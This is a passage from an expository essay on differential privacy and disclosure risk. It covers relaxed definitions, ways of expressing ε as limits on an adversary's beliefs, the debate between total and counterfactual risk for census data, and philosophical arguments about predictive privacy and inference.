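One reason is that noise from the normal distribution, the bell curve, can't meet the strict version. Its tails fall so quickly that the ratio grows without limit for extreme outputs. Such outputs are extremely rare, and δ allows for them.

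The allowance δ also brings back the problem with additive rules. The procedure that publishes one random person's record satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of people. So does a procedure that publishes the entire database with probability 1/n and otherwise publishes nothing. A publisher therefore has to set δ far below 1/n.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the relaxed version still limits beliefs if δ is below about ε²/n, which is about 0.00001 for 1,000 people and ε = 0.1. At that value of δ, however, their theorem allows the limit to fail for at least one participant with a probability of up to 4√(nδ), or around 40%. To bring this figure down to 1%, the publisher would need a δ of about six in a billion.

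The theorem also assumes that the attacker's initial beliefs are accurate, and Kifer and colleagues show what can happen when they aren't. Suppose all 100 people in a dataset are Hispanic, including Jessie, but an attacker is sure that the other 99 are not and gives Jessie a 1% chance of being Hispanic. The publisher adds normally distributed noise to the count of Hispanic people and releases 101.3. The attacker thinks the true count must be 0 or 1. A release of 101.3 is extremely unlikely in either case, but it is much more likely if the count is 1, so the attacker becomes almost certain that Jessie is Hispanic. If the publisher had replaced her record with a stand-in, the attacker's estimate would have stayed at 1%. Kifer and colleagues call this a perceived breach, because an attacker who saw 101.3 ought to doubt their original beliefs. Strict differential privacy prevents perceived breaches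 too.

The strict limit can fail with probability greater than δ, as Kifer and colleagues and Kazan and colleagues point out, although people often describe δ as the probability of failure, as de Fondeville does. δ limits the probability of an output that would have been impossible if one person's data had been different. Kazan and colleagues give a formula for converting the relaxed version into a usable statement about beliefs. It allows a failure rate somewhat larger than δ, such as 1%, in return for a limit very close to the original ε.

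### Turning epsilon into an adversary's gain

Few people deciding whether to join a study can interpret an ε of 0.1, so several researchers have translated it into more familiar terms. Kifer and colleagues revise the imaginary game so that the publisher replaces Jessie's record with a random one instead of blanking it. The random record is drawn from what the attacker would expect of Jessie after seeing everyone else's data, so it reflects her community but contains nothing specific to her. The attacker then gives each output the same overall probability in both games, so the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel. This leaves only one factor of e^ε, which applies to the probability of a claim rather than its odds.

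Kifer and colleagues also treat the attacker as someone running a statistical test. At ε = 0.1, an attacker willing to accuse 1% of innocent people can correctly identify at most 1.1% of guilty ones, which is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 4, the maximum is 55%.

Kazan and colleagues describe a staff survey that asks whether employees feel supported by their manager. The manager thinks one employee has a 50% chance of answering no and knows that everyone else will answer yes. If the company publishes the totals with ε = 0.1, the manager's estimate of that chance will stay between about 48% and 52%. With a δ of one in ten million, it will stay in that range at least 99% of the time. De Fondeville, of Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, borrows the idea of relative risk from epidemiology. Under strict differential privacy, a release can multiply an attacker's belief that someone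 is in the dataset by at most e^ε.

| What the limit applies to | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that would be 15% with the record blanked (Kasiviswanathan and Smith) | 12.6% to 17.7% | 2.3% to 56.6% |
| A belief that would be 15% with a random stand-in (Kifer and colleagues) | 13.6% to 16.6% | 5.5% to 40.8% |
| A well-informed adversary's initial belief of 50% (Kazan and colleagues) | 48% to 52% | 27% to 73% |
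| Correct identifications at 1% false alarms (Kifer and colleagues) | at most 1.1% | at most 2.7% |
| Growth in belief about membership (de Fondeville) | at most 1.105 times | at most 2.72 times |

These are worst cases across all procedures that satisfy the definition, and many of those procedures reveal less. The rows also use different comparisons, so a publisher that quotes one should say what the adversary knows and what happens in the imaginary alternative.

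Pathiraja and Reiter work in the opposite direction, starting with a tolerable gain and deriving ε from it. The publisher decides how far a release may raise the odds of a sensitive claim about a member, relative to the odds for the same person as a non-member. In one of their examples, the publisher allows at most a doubling if the adversary initially thinks membership makes no difference to the claim, and up to a tenfold increase if the adversary initially thinks the claim much less likely for members. The publisher then chooses an ε small enough for every case. Since changing a value can result in a privacy loss of 2ε under the add-or-remove version, a limit of two requires an ε of about 0.35 or less.

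Their method, unlike that of Kasiviswanathan and Smith, assumes that the adversary's beliefs about everyone else don't depend on whether Alice is in the data or on what her record contains. Pathiraja and Reiter think this is reasonable for cancer status in a large dataset, but not in a small one where the adversary knows the total number of cases, or when records depend on one another. They also allow for cases where membership itself is informative. If a study recruits mainly people who are ill, an adversary who learns that Alice took part has more reason to think she is ill, even before anyone publishes a result.

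### Why general knowledge does not count as a breach

Supporters of this view think the insurer's new belief about smokers is the kind of thing research is for, not a leak they have failed to stop. Kifer and colleagues make the case with an example that Dwork and Pottenger discussed in 2013, the long American study that linked smoking to cancer. The study was valuable because people could apply its findings to smokers who had never taken part. A doctor who warns a patient to quit makes the same inference as an insurer who raises the patient's premium. If that inference is a breach of privacy, the researchers could have avoided it only by discovering nothing, and both the doctor and the insurer have benefited from it.

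Kifer and colleagues add that Alice's record did not cause the insurer's conclusion if the insurer would have reached nearly the same one with her record changed and everything else left alone. In that case, the researchers have not revealed what she told them. The specialists who defended the Census Bureau's methods in 2021 relied on the same distinction between conclusions that a person's record causes and those it does not.

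Both arguments give good reasons not to blame a publisher for every inference its findings make possible, but they don't show that such inferences are harmless or that people are wrong to resent them. Kifer and colleagues themselves distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, from confidentiality, an organisation's ability to prevent disclosure of the information it has collected. They note that computer scientists often call confidentiality "privacy", and they do the same. Alice could therefore agree that the researchers kept her record confidential and still think the insurer had intruded on her privacy.

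### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy doesn't limit what the insurer ends up believing about Alice. If the insurer would be 99% sure she is ill when her data is left out of the dataset, it can be just as sure when her data is included.

The protection also weakens for groups. Changing the records of k people can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.65 for a family of five and about 22,000 for 100 people. Dwork expects this, because a study that hid every fact about large groups would be useless. But a secret shared by a whole family therefore gets less protection than one person's secret.

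Repeated releases also weaken the protection. If a publisher added fresh noise each time someone asked for the same count, a reader could average the answers and recover the true figure. The values of ε add up across releases, so the publisher has to add more noise to each answer or eventually stop answering. Kazan and colleagues consider releases with an ε of 0.05 each and an adversary whose belief starts at 50%. If the ε values are simply added, the highest possible belief passes 80% after 28 releases. More careful accounting, which allows for a small chance of failure, raises the number of releases to 96.

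A publisher can obscure this by choosing a narrow unit of protection. In another of their examples, a subscription service publishes statistics every day and reports a small privacy loss per user per day. An adversary who starts out 50% sure that someone subscribes could, in the worst case, be 83% sure after a week, 96% sure after a month and more than 99% sure after 58 days. Each daily figure would be correct, but subscribers would need the yearly figure to judge their risk.

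Applying differential privacy to a release also does not protect the original records. A thief who copies the database, or a court that subpoenas it, gets the data without the noise. Dwork presents the method as an answer to a problem that remains even when access to the records is perfectly secure.

Finally, a procedure can satisfy the definition with any finite ε, however large. At ε = 10, the odds of a claim about Alice could differ by a factor of about 485 million depending on whether the publisher used her data. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question. Until a publisher reveals its ε, participants who are told that it uses differential privacy learn very little about their risk.

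## The view that the total risk to a person is what counts

Suppose Alice is ill, has already given the researchers her data, and wants to know how likely her insurer is to find out. She can't learn this from an ε of 0.1, which limits only the difference her record makes. In *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system*, Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) argue that people in a dataset should care about this likelihood, and that American statistical agencies should judge every method of protection by it.

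Hotz and colleagues, most of them economists, take their measure from work that the statisticians Duncan and Lambert published in 1986. An intruder has some outside data about a person, along with a file that an agency has released. The total risk is the probability, given both sources, that the intruder can link the person to the right record and work out a confidential value in it. By Bayes' rule,

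total risk = initial probability × (probability of this release if the intruder's claim is true ÷ probability of this release overall).

Without the linking step, the calculation for Alice is 5% × 3 = 15%. The initial 5% counts towards the total even though the researchers had nothing to do with it. Hotz and colleagues stress that people face some risk even if an agency publishes nothing.

The formal definition covers less than the idea behind it. If an insurer applies a published rate to Alice without finding her record, that creates no risk under the definition. Jarmin and colleagues, who oppose the view, also consider a stronger version without the linking step. Even that version covers only people in the data, so it doesn't protect Alice if she stayed out of the study.

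### Why a ratio can mislead

Suppose one release raises the chance that a person's illness comes to light from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another raises it from 90% to 91%. The first release looks much worse as a ratio, because it doubles the risk, while the second increases it by about a hundredth. But if exposure would cost each person $10,000, the first release raises the expected loss from $10 to $20, and the second raises it from $9,000 to $9,100.

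Hotz and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Charles Manski, a co-author. Some epidemiological studies report only the relative risk of dying from one cause or another. Patients care about the probability that they will die, so they may worry about a small relative increase in a high risk but not about a large relative increase in a tiny one.

The dollar figures support only part of this argument. An agency deciding whether to publish needs to know that the releases would cost these people $10 and $100. The $9,000 doesn't affect the decision, because the second person faces that loss either way. The decision therefore depends on the difference between the risk before and the risk after, and Kazan and colleagues read Hotz and colleagues as favouring differences over ratios. The total itself matters when harm jumps at a threshold. If an insurer turns away everyone it considers more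 than 90% likely to be ill, someone whose estimated risk rises from 90% to 91% is refused a policy, while a rise from 50% to 51% has no effect.

Hotz and colleagues also argue that a publisher can't determine the total risk from ε. They cite simulations by McClure and Reiter (2012) in which the relative risk was low while the total stayed high. When the total was very low, a publisher could safely have allowed a larger relative increase. They also cite an analysis of several ways to add noise to a file, all with ε set at 1. Depending on where the noise was added, an intruder could correctly match from 0.03% to 12% of the original records.

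They go too far in treating the before-and-after ratio as the quantity that differential privacy limits. The smoking study could have tripled the insurer's estimate for Alice even under a very small ε.

They admit that total risk is hard to measure, since it depends on what the intruder knows. They also accept Dwork and Naor's proof that some side information can push the risk above any threshold. They argue that a publisher should still make assumptions about intruders and estimate a range of risks, because the difficulty of measuring total risk doesn't justify measuring the wrong thing instead.

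### The reply from the Census Bureau

Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Census Bureau, replied in 2023 by extending the medical analogy. Doctors choose a treatment by asking how it would change a patient's chance of dying, not by looking at the overall chance. The with-and-without comparison resembles a clinical trial, which compares patients given a medicine with patients given a placebo. This is a good answer for someone choosing a treatment, but a patient still needs to know the overall chance for other decisions, such as whether to write a will.

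Jarmin and colleagues also listed 13 requirements for a measure of risk and rated each competing framework on every requirement as met, not met, or possible but unproven. The with-and-without comparison meets nine, the before-and-after comparison meets eight, and total risk meets three, or only one if the intruder has to link a person to a record.

No framework can meet all 13 requirements. One of them is that the published data should support any number of accurate analyses that nobody specified in advance. Such data would let anyone reconstruct the confidential records, so no method that protects the records can meet this requirement.

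Total risk without linking falls behind on seven requirements:

| Requirement | Total risk | Before-and-after | With-and-without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release that tells nobody anything counts as low risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| General inference is not a breach | No | Yes | Yes |
| The measure copes with many kinds of adversary | No | Yes | Yes |
| The public can check the method | Unproven | Yes | Yes |
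| The risks of separate releases add up predictably | Unproven | Unproven | Yes |
| The measure copes with wrong assumptions | Unproven | Yes | Yes |
| The computing effort is manageable | No | Unproven | Unproven |

To illustrate the first row, Jarmin and colleagues imagine a neighbour who is certain that someone took part in the census and has a very good idea of that person's race and marital status. The bureau then publishes only a national population count, with so much noise that it is useless. The neighbour learns nothing, but the total risk is as high as before, so a strict cap on total risk would block the release.

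Their example of general inference is Montana, where 89% of residents in 2010 were "White Alone". Anyone who knows this can guess a Montanan's race with 89% accuracy. If the bureau treated such accuracy as a threat, it would have to withhold the state's figures. But readers who knew that the bureau withheld figures for racially uniform places could then guess that Montana was one, so the bureau would also have to withhold figures for other places to hide why it had withheld Montana's.

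### Do the requirements assume the answer?

Jarmin and colleagues call their requirements "relatively non-controversial", but one of them, that general inference is never a breach, is the point in dispute. Total risk includes whatever an adversary can infer from general patterns, so it was bound to fail that requirement. Anyone who accepts the requirement has already rejected the view that total risk is what counts.

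The neighbour example is harder to dismiss, because even someone who cares only about total risk gains nothing if the bureau withholds a figure that leaves the total unchanged. *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) argues that the public may care about total risk, but accepts that a fair judgement of any release has to account for the risk that existed beforehand. People can use total risk to judge how exposed they are, but a publisher can't decide what to release from total risk alone.

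The requirement about many kinds of adversary adds little to this. Total risk fails it for the same reason, because some neighbour already knows almost everything about almost everyone. Without the first three rows of the table, the with-and-without comparison still meets the most requirements, six, compared with five for the before-and-after comparison and three for total risk. Most of its remaining lead over total risk comes from "unproven" marks, which Jarmin and colleagues use for questions that need more research.

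The requirement that risks add up predictably doesn't assume an answer to whether being in a dataset should let others learn more about you. The two hospitals each published tables that looked safe by themselves but together revealed that a patient had AIDS. An agency that runs more than a hundred censuses and surveys needs a way to anticipate this, and it can do so by adding up the ε values of its separate releases. Hotz and colleagues object that a fixed limit on total ε would stop an agency from publishing further statistics even when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Jarmin and colleagues reply that ε only measures the risk, and that an agency can always decide that a new release is worth more risk.

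The requirement about wrong assumptions is a less fair test, because it partly favors the with-and-without comparison for leaving out the hardest part of the problem. Differential privacy meets the requirement only because it doesn't measure that part, which is how likely the adversary is to be right.

One of the paper's examples shows why it is hard to do without the total risk. Suppose a dataset reveals that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postcode have cancer. Jarmin and colleagues consider this a breach, because it exposes all ten men even if nobody can tell which record belongs to whom. Suppose also that an adversary started out thinking every cancer rate equally likely. If the dataset had left out one man and shown nine cases out of nine, the adversary would have put that man's chance of having cancer at 10 in 11, or 91%. Including his record therefore adds only 9 points,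 while the total risk is 100%. Differential privacy would still forbid publishing the exact table, but only because it also has to protect against adversaries who would learn nothing about the tenth man from the other nine.

### The 2024 exchange

In a 2024 letter, *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*, Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues again argued that total risk is central to decisions about public data. Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues went further in another 2024 letter, *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al*, denying that the with-and-without comparison measures respondents' disclosure risk at all.

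Whether they are right depends on what makes the "without" case a fair baseline. Jarmin and colleagues (2023) reason that people can protect themselves by staying out of a survey or returning a blank form. If someone considers that enough protection, a world without their data is a safe one to compare against. But if Alice's insurer would be 99% sure of her illness with or without her data, she has no reason to call that world safe. The baseline is also odd for a census, because everyone is supposed to take part. The comparison measures a real part of the risk, but respondents could easily mistake it for the whole.

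Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al*, thanked their critics in a single paragraph and credited outside researchers with improving the census system, but didn't answer any of the arguments.

### What a publisher can control

In its 2024 report, a National Academies panel advising the Census Bureau on a long-running survey of incomes and benefits found measures of both relative and total risk useful. A publisher can control the relative risk because it decides what to release, but it can't control what intruders already know. The total shows how much risk people face after the release, such as one in 100 or one in a million. The panel concluded that an agency may measure risk on either scale, but it did not formally recommend using both.

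An earlier panel took a narrower position. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) defined the threat from inference as learning facts about a person that nobody could have deduced if that person had not contributed data. By that definition, only people who contribute data can be at risk.

The 2024 report also shows how hard it is to estimate the total risk. To test the survey's public files, the Census Bureau tried to link about 28,000 of their records to more than 90 million tax and social security records. It divided the country into areas and used two standard measures of how closely records resembled each other. It found no confirmed matches in 72.2% of the areas with one measure and in 13.9% with the other. The panel warned that such tests can establish only a minimum risk, because a real intruder may have better data or a better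 method.

A publisher willing to assume an adversary's starting belief can use ε to limit the total risk. *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) describes a 2011 method by Lee and Clifton for choosing ε based on what a hypothetical adversary would end up believing. Suppose a publisher uses the version of differential privacy that protects a record's value, and wants to keep the adversary's belief in a sensitive fact below 5%. Suppose also that the adversary already knows everyone else's records. If the adversary starts at 1%, ε can be up to about 1.65. If the adversary starts at 4%, ε can be no more than about 0.23. If the adversary starts at 6%, no value of ε will work, because the belief would be above 5% even if nothing were published.

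Jarmin and colleagues allow for this kind of calculation. They agree that a tenfold increase may be acceptable if the adversary starts at 0.01%, but less so if the adversary starts higher. In an appendix, they add that an agency could measure the public's losses by total risk and still use ε as the setting it adjusts. They don't suggest that anyone could carry out the full calculation.

Publishers can also reduce the total risk without changing ε. Researchers who use confidential American data in secure centres can be fined or lose access if they misuse it, and Hotz and colleagues suggest using such penalties more widely to deter attacks. *Ten quick tips for protecting health data* treats data-sharing agreements as part of the protection when institutions exchange data privately, while open data may need much heavier de-identification.

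### Limits on total risk in medical research

Medical regulators already limit one form of total risk. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* uses a threshold of 0.09 from European Medicines Agency and Health Canada guidance. Applied to the worst case, this threshold requires each patient to share identifying characteristics, such as age and sex, with at least ten others, so that an intruder has at most a 1 in 11 chance of picking the right record. But a group of 11 patients who all have the same disease would also meet this threshold, and anyone who knew that a person belonged to the group would know the diagnosis. The study therefore also checks whether an intruder who found the right record would learn something new.

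The result depends heavily on what the publisher assumes about the intruder. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* scored 70 clinical trial datasets. If the intruder knows that the target took part in the trial, every record in 50 of the datasets has a re-identification risk above 10%. If the intruder doesn't know this, the same is true of only eight.

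Some recent work combines the measures. For normally distributed noise, which sets no upper limit on the relative risk, de Fondeville proposes a limit tied to a chosen level of confidence. In October 2026, *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* (Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler, 2026) set out a biomedical journal's less mathematical rule. The journal's editors imagined an insurer, an employer and an acquaintance who each knew that a patient had taken part in a study, and asked whether a published table of laboratory results could harm that patient. Any of them would have to find the patient's row, learn something new from it, and be able to use it against the patient. The editors judged this very unlikely for routine results from large studies, and they will generally publish such results once the data have been anonymised. For small studies, rare diseases and stigmatising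 conditions, they may remove details, restrict access or withhold the individual results.

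## The view that guessing from general patterns can itself violate privacy

Even if Alice stays out of the smoking study, her insurer can use the result to raise its estimate of her risk from 5% to 15%. She has no grounds for complaint under either the with-and-without comparison or Hotz and colleagues' formal measure of total risk. On the fourth view, the insurer's guess may still violate her privacy.

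The best-known example involves the American retailer Target. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how analysts studied the small share of Target's customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry. They worked out what was distinctive about these women's shopping, then searched other customers' records for the same habits to find those who were likely to be pregnant. A woman who had never joined the registry could still receive a pregnancy score, because her purchases could be compared with a pattern learned from women who had.

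Researchers use the term *attribute inference* for working out an unknown fact about a person from a data release and other facts about them. People who object to it may be claiming one or more of three things: that it reduces the person's privacy, because somebody now knows more about them; that it wrongs the person by breaching a right; or that it causes harm, such as a higher insurance premium. Loss of privacy and harm can occur separately. A friend who correctly guesses that a woman is pregnant and says nothing has reduced her privacy but done her no harm. If a lender wrongly predicts that a customer is ill and turns him down, it harms him even though it has learned nothing true about him.

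### The few who disclose and the many they expose

Barocas and Nissenbaum call Target's method an example of the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose a fact about themselves determine what companies can infer about everyone who resembles them. Refusing to disclose protects people less as the group that does disclose becomes more representative. Removing names doesn't help either, because a company may not need to match medical files to particular people if it can estimate who has a condition from things that are easy to observe.

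The minority who disclose the information can be very small. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) notes that even if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation in their profiles, the company has several million examples it could use to train a model to estimate everyone else's. The information needed about each target can also be trivial. Mühlhoff cites a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues that predicted sexual orientation, political views and use of addictive substances from Facebook "likes", and a 2019 study that predicted conditions such as depression and diabetes from users' activity on the site.

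Differential privacy does not restore Alice's power to protect herself by refusing to join a study, because the result is nearly the same whether or not she joins. Supporters of the with-and-without comparison find this reassuring, but on Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument it means that asking for her consent gives her hardly any control over what others can infer about her.

### Predictive privacy

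The term "predictive privacy" comes from an earlier paper by Mühlhoff (2021). Someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge. The 2021 definition also requires that the prediction lead to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom, while the 2023 definition requires only that it could result in unequal treatment.

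Alice's case meets both definitions if she doesn't know what her insurer is doing. If the insurer works out the 15% but doesn't use it, the case meets only the later definition. In 2021, Mühlhoff left open whether a prediction alone is a violation, in order to concentrate on systems with tangible effects.

Neither definition requires the prediction to be correct, partly because of what Mühlhoff calls the "prediction gap". A statistical finding describes a population and assigns probabilities to different outcomes, whereas a decision about one person often bets on a single outcome. If a model gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of defaulting and the bank treats her as a defaulter, it ignores the 40% chance that she would have repaid. Mühlhoff's own example is a smoker. The correlation between smoking and cancer is a statistical finding, but the claim that this particular smoker is more likely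 to develop cancer is a bet.

The gap is easier to see in the bank's decision than in the insurer's. An insurer can charge Alice according to a 15% risk without assuming that she is ill, and across a thousand similar smokers its prices may turn out about right. On Mühlhoff's account, though, treating people according to predictions is generally wrong even when the predictions are reasonable. This objection doesn't extend to a doctor who tells Alice to quit, because she presumably went to the doctor wanting to know her risks, so the prediction is neither secret nor against her will.

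Mühlhoff does not want to suppress every finding that makes predictions possible, and considers some beneficial, such as the link between smoking and cancer. Mühlhoff contrasts this with a model that detects a rare, incurable genetic disease from data that anyone can easily obtain. If researchers published the model, employers and insurers could apply it to people who don't know they have the disease and might never want to know. Mühlhoff thinks the two cases should be judged separately, which makes predictive privacy much less demanding than the strict ideal.

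Differential privacy offers these people limited protection. Mühlhoff distinguishes intrusion, where someone steals confidential data, from re-identification, where someone finds a person in anonymised data, and lists differential privacy as a defence only against re-identification. Prediction requires neither. Bank advisers and recruiters made predictions from stereotypes long before computers, but a company can apply a trained model to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

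Some of these harms may be matters of discrimination rather than privacy. Mühlhoff contrasts intrusion, which threatens confidential data, with prediction, which threatens fairness and equal treatment. Discrimination law would cover the premium and the refused loan, but not everything that the woman with the pregnancy score has lost. Even if Target treats her no worse than its other customers, it has taken away her choice of when to tell people.

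### Data as a relation between people

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, uses two versions of a hypothetical case to show that giving people more control over their own data would not solve the problem. In one, officials photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody and add the picture to an FBI dataset. A company uses the dataset to build a tattoo-recognition tool, and a police officer later detains Ben as a suspected gang member because he has the same tattoo. Giving Adam a right to refuse would probably have protected Ben too, since Adam did not want to help.

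In the other version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts the picture on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and builds the same tool. Adam has no complaint, because he agreed to share the picture and approves of the use, but the police still detain Ben.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical" and the relation between Adam and Ben "horizontal". Data law deals mostly with vertical relations, by giving people rights against whoever collects their data. Ben's interest depends on what the picture lets the police conclude about people with that tattoo, regardless of whose picture the company used. Everyone with the tattoo shares this interest.

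The company collects Adam's picture because of what it reveals about people like Ben. For this reason, Viljoen thinks it misdescribes the business to call the effect on Ben an externality, as economists might, meaning a harm to someone outside a transaction. Pollution is a typical externality, and a factory owner would gladly do without it.

This is why Adam's consent can't settle the matter. But a horizontal relation isn't wrong in itself. For example, the medical study that leads a doctor to warn Alice also connects her with strangers who share one of her habits. Viljoen accepts that such relations can be valuable and considers them wrong when they create or deepen social inequality. As a remedy, Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions weigh the interests of everyone affected, including people who never supplied any data. On this view, whether Ben has been wronged depends less on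 what the police know about him than on whether a tattoo is a fair reason to detain anyone.

### Can an inference breach a right?

Philosophers have approached the question by asking what people give up when they let others see something. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) begins with Radar, a web app that the British and Irish charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. It did not inform the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Within days, opponents had started a petition accusing the charity of breaching people's privacy, and Samaritans closed the app permanently nine days after the launch.

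The charity's position resembles that of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held in 1975 that people can waive their right to privacy over something by accident, for example by leaving a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson think the same logic would cover whatever an observer can infer from the picture. They reject Thomson's view because they think people can waive a right only intentionally. On their account, someone who deliberately publishes one fact keeps their right over a second fact that they did not realise the first would reveal.

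Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA sequence online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She has a rare genetic disorder that she has kept secret, and she doesn't know that a specialist can detect it from the sequence. A researcher called Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he has violated her right to privacy, even though she published all of her own data that he used.

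Their account has the odd consequence that Alice's right over her health risk may depend on how widely known the link between smoking and lung disease is. If she let people see her smoke before anyone knew about the link, she can't have meant to reveal her risk, so she may keep a right over it. Once everybody knows about the link, a person who smokes in public can foresee what others will infer. As any finding becomes better known, it gets harder for people to say that they revealed its implications by accident.

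Rumbold and Wilson also face the objection that people infer private facts about one another all the time. They accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and made an effort to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy merely by thinking. But they add that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, and that people need to hold back only when they have reason to think that a fact was once private and that the person would want it to stay so. They also hold that infringing a right is not always wrong overall. For example, telling your family that your sister has lost her job may infringe her privacy and still be justified if they can then support her.

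*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the opposite position. Under Mainz's "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often talks about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones does vote Republican and would rather Tim didn't know. Jones volunteered the details about his truck and the data were public, so Mainz finds it hard to see which step could have violated a right. Mainz adds that if drawing the conclusion were itself a violation, then a mere thought could violate someone's rights, which many theorists deny.

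The two sides' examples conflict less than they seem to, because Brian told the newspapers while Tim told nobody, and Mainz's principle permits only drawing an inference, not publishing it. The main disagreement is over Holmes, who sets out to discover something he knows Annabel is hiding and keeps it to himself. Some philosophers support Rumbold and Wilson's side by comparing prediction to an X-ray of a private safe. If both methods reveal the contents about equally reliably, they ask, why should only the X-ray be objectionable? On Mainz's principle, the X-ray is objectionable because it takes information its user had no right to, while the prediction starts from information its user already held legitimately.

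Under that answer, much depends on how the user obtained the information. Mainz accepts that companies have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately, and that inferences based on it may be illegitimate too. Tim clearly obtained his information legitimately, through conversations with Jones, but a retailer may not have if its customers never understood what they were agreeing to when they joined a loyalty scheme.

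Mainz also accepts that an inference can leave a person with less privacy even if it breaches no right. Munch describes the reverse case in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, arguing that the US National Security Agency may have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy. A simpler example is a thief who steals a diary and never opens it.

| Case | Does anyone learn a fact about the person? | Does it breach a right or violate privacy? | Does it cause harm? |
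|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes deduces Annabel's illness and tells nobody | Yes | It infringes a right (Rumbold and Wilson); no (Mainz) | No |
| An insurer infers Alice's raised risk and charges her more without her knowledge | Yes | Yes (Mühlhoff); not if it obtained its information legitimately (Mainz) | Yes |
| A lender secretly and wrongly predicts that a customer is ill, and refuses a loan | No | Yes (Mühlhoff) | Yes |

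Alice's strongest complaint is therefore that she was harmed, which nobody in this debate denies. She is also right that she has less privacy, although the insurer has learned only that she has a higher risk of illness, not that she is ill. It is much less certain whether the insurer has breached one of her rights.

### How well inference works under differential privacy

In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang measured how much of this kind of inference is still possible after a publisher adds noise. They used three datasets of 500,000 records each, drawn from US census data, and treated education, occupation and salary as the sensitive facts.

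Han and Wang's adversary knows some ordinary characteristics of the target, such as gender and race. The adversary looks up two noisy counts, the number of people who share those characteristics and the number of those who also have, say, a particular occupation. Dividing the second count by the first estimates the chance that the target has that occupation. They counted a disclosure if the fact was at least three times as common in the target's group as in the whole dataset and the noisy estimate had at least a 70% chance of falling within 20% of the group's true rate.

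At ε = 0.5, the education and occupation datasets produced many disclosures. In several of them, the fact was more than 20 times as common in the group as in the whole dataset, and the estimate was almost certain to be within 20% of the true rate. The salary dataset produced none at that setting. It recorded more characteristics, so the publisher had to release 30 tables instead of 12 and add more noise to each.

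Lowering ε to 0.01 removed every disclosure, but the published counts were then wrong by an average of about 400% for education and occupation and about 2,200% for salary. To keep the average error to 10%, the publisher needed an ε of about 0.5 for education and occupation and 2 for salary, and disclosures were common again at those settings.

The smoking study would also count as a disclosure under this definition, since smokers have three times the general population's rate of lung disease. If the researchers published the exact number of participants and added noise to the count of 150 cases at ε = 0.1, the published count would fall between 120 and 180, within 20% of the truth, about 95% of the time.

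Han and Wang measured how well an adversary can recover a group's rate, not how often the adversary guesses correctly about an individual. If 1% of all workers have some occupation and 20% of the target's group have it, the group's rate is 20 times the overall rate, but an adversary who assigned that occupation to everyone in the group would be wrong four times out of five. Han and Wang also proved that the estimated rate for a large enough group is almost certain to be close to the true rate, because the noise doesn't grow with the group's size.

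Supporters of differential privacy would call this success. Han and Wang quote a 2005 paper, co-written by Dwork, according to which people can't hope to keep private what others can learn about them from sources other than their own record. They reply that if someone accurately infers Alice's HIV status from protected statistics, and she wants to keep it private, that person has breached her privacy even if the data never included her. The experiment doesn't show which position is right, but it does show that a publisher who agrees with Han and Wang can't solve the problem by adding more noise and still keep the statistics useful.

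### Limits on publication or rules on use

Critics of the fourth view can argue that requiring Alice's consent is the wrong remedy, since she could not have prevented the finding by staying out of the study. To prevent the finding the insurer relies on, she would need a right to stop a thousand other people from telling researchers about their own lungs. Even that might not be enough, since another team could find the same link among smokers in another country.

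Mühlhoff accepts part of this drawback. On this account, a person who lets a platform use their data is deciding for many others too, so they have a duty to consider what the data could reveal about those people. That duty seems reasonable for someone clicking through a social network's terms, but it is a lot to ask of a smoker with lung disease who joins a study to help others avoid the disease.

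An alternative is to regulate how people use the finding rather than restrict the finding itself. A law could forbid insurers from charging smokers more, while doctors and smokers still benefited from the research. Police rules could require more than a matching tattoo before an officer detains someone. These rules would address the harm without requiring anyone to decide whether Alice had a right not to have others make guesses about her.

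Barocas and Nissenbaum want something similar, and they use medicine as a model. Before a patient sees a consent form, an ethics board has asked whether the study is just and whether its benefits justify the risks. For commercial data, they argue, consent or anonymisation has usually been enough to make almost any practice permissible. They want people to judge the practices directly and decide which choices companies may offer their customers.

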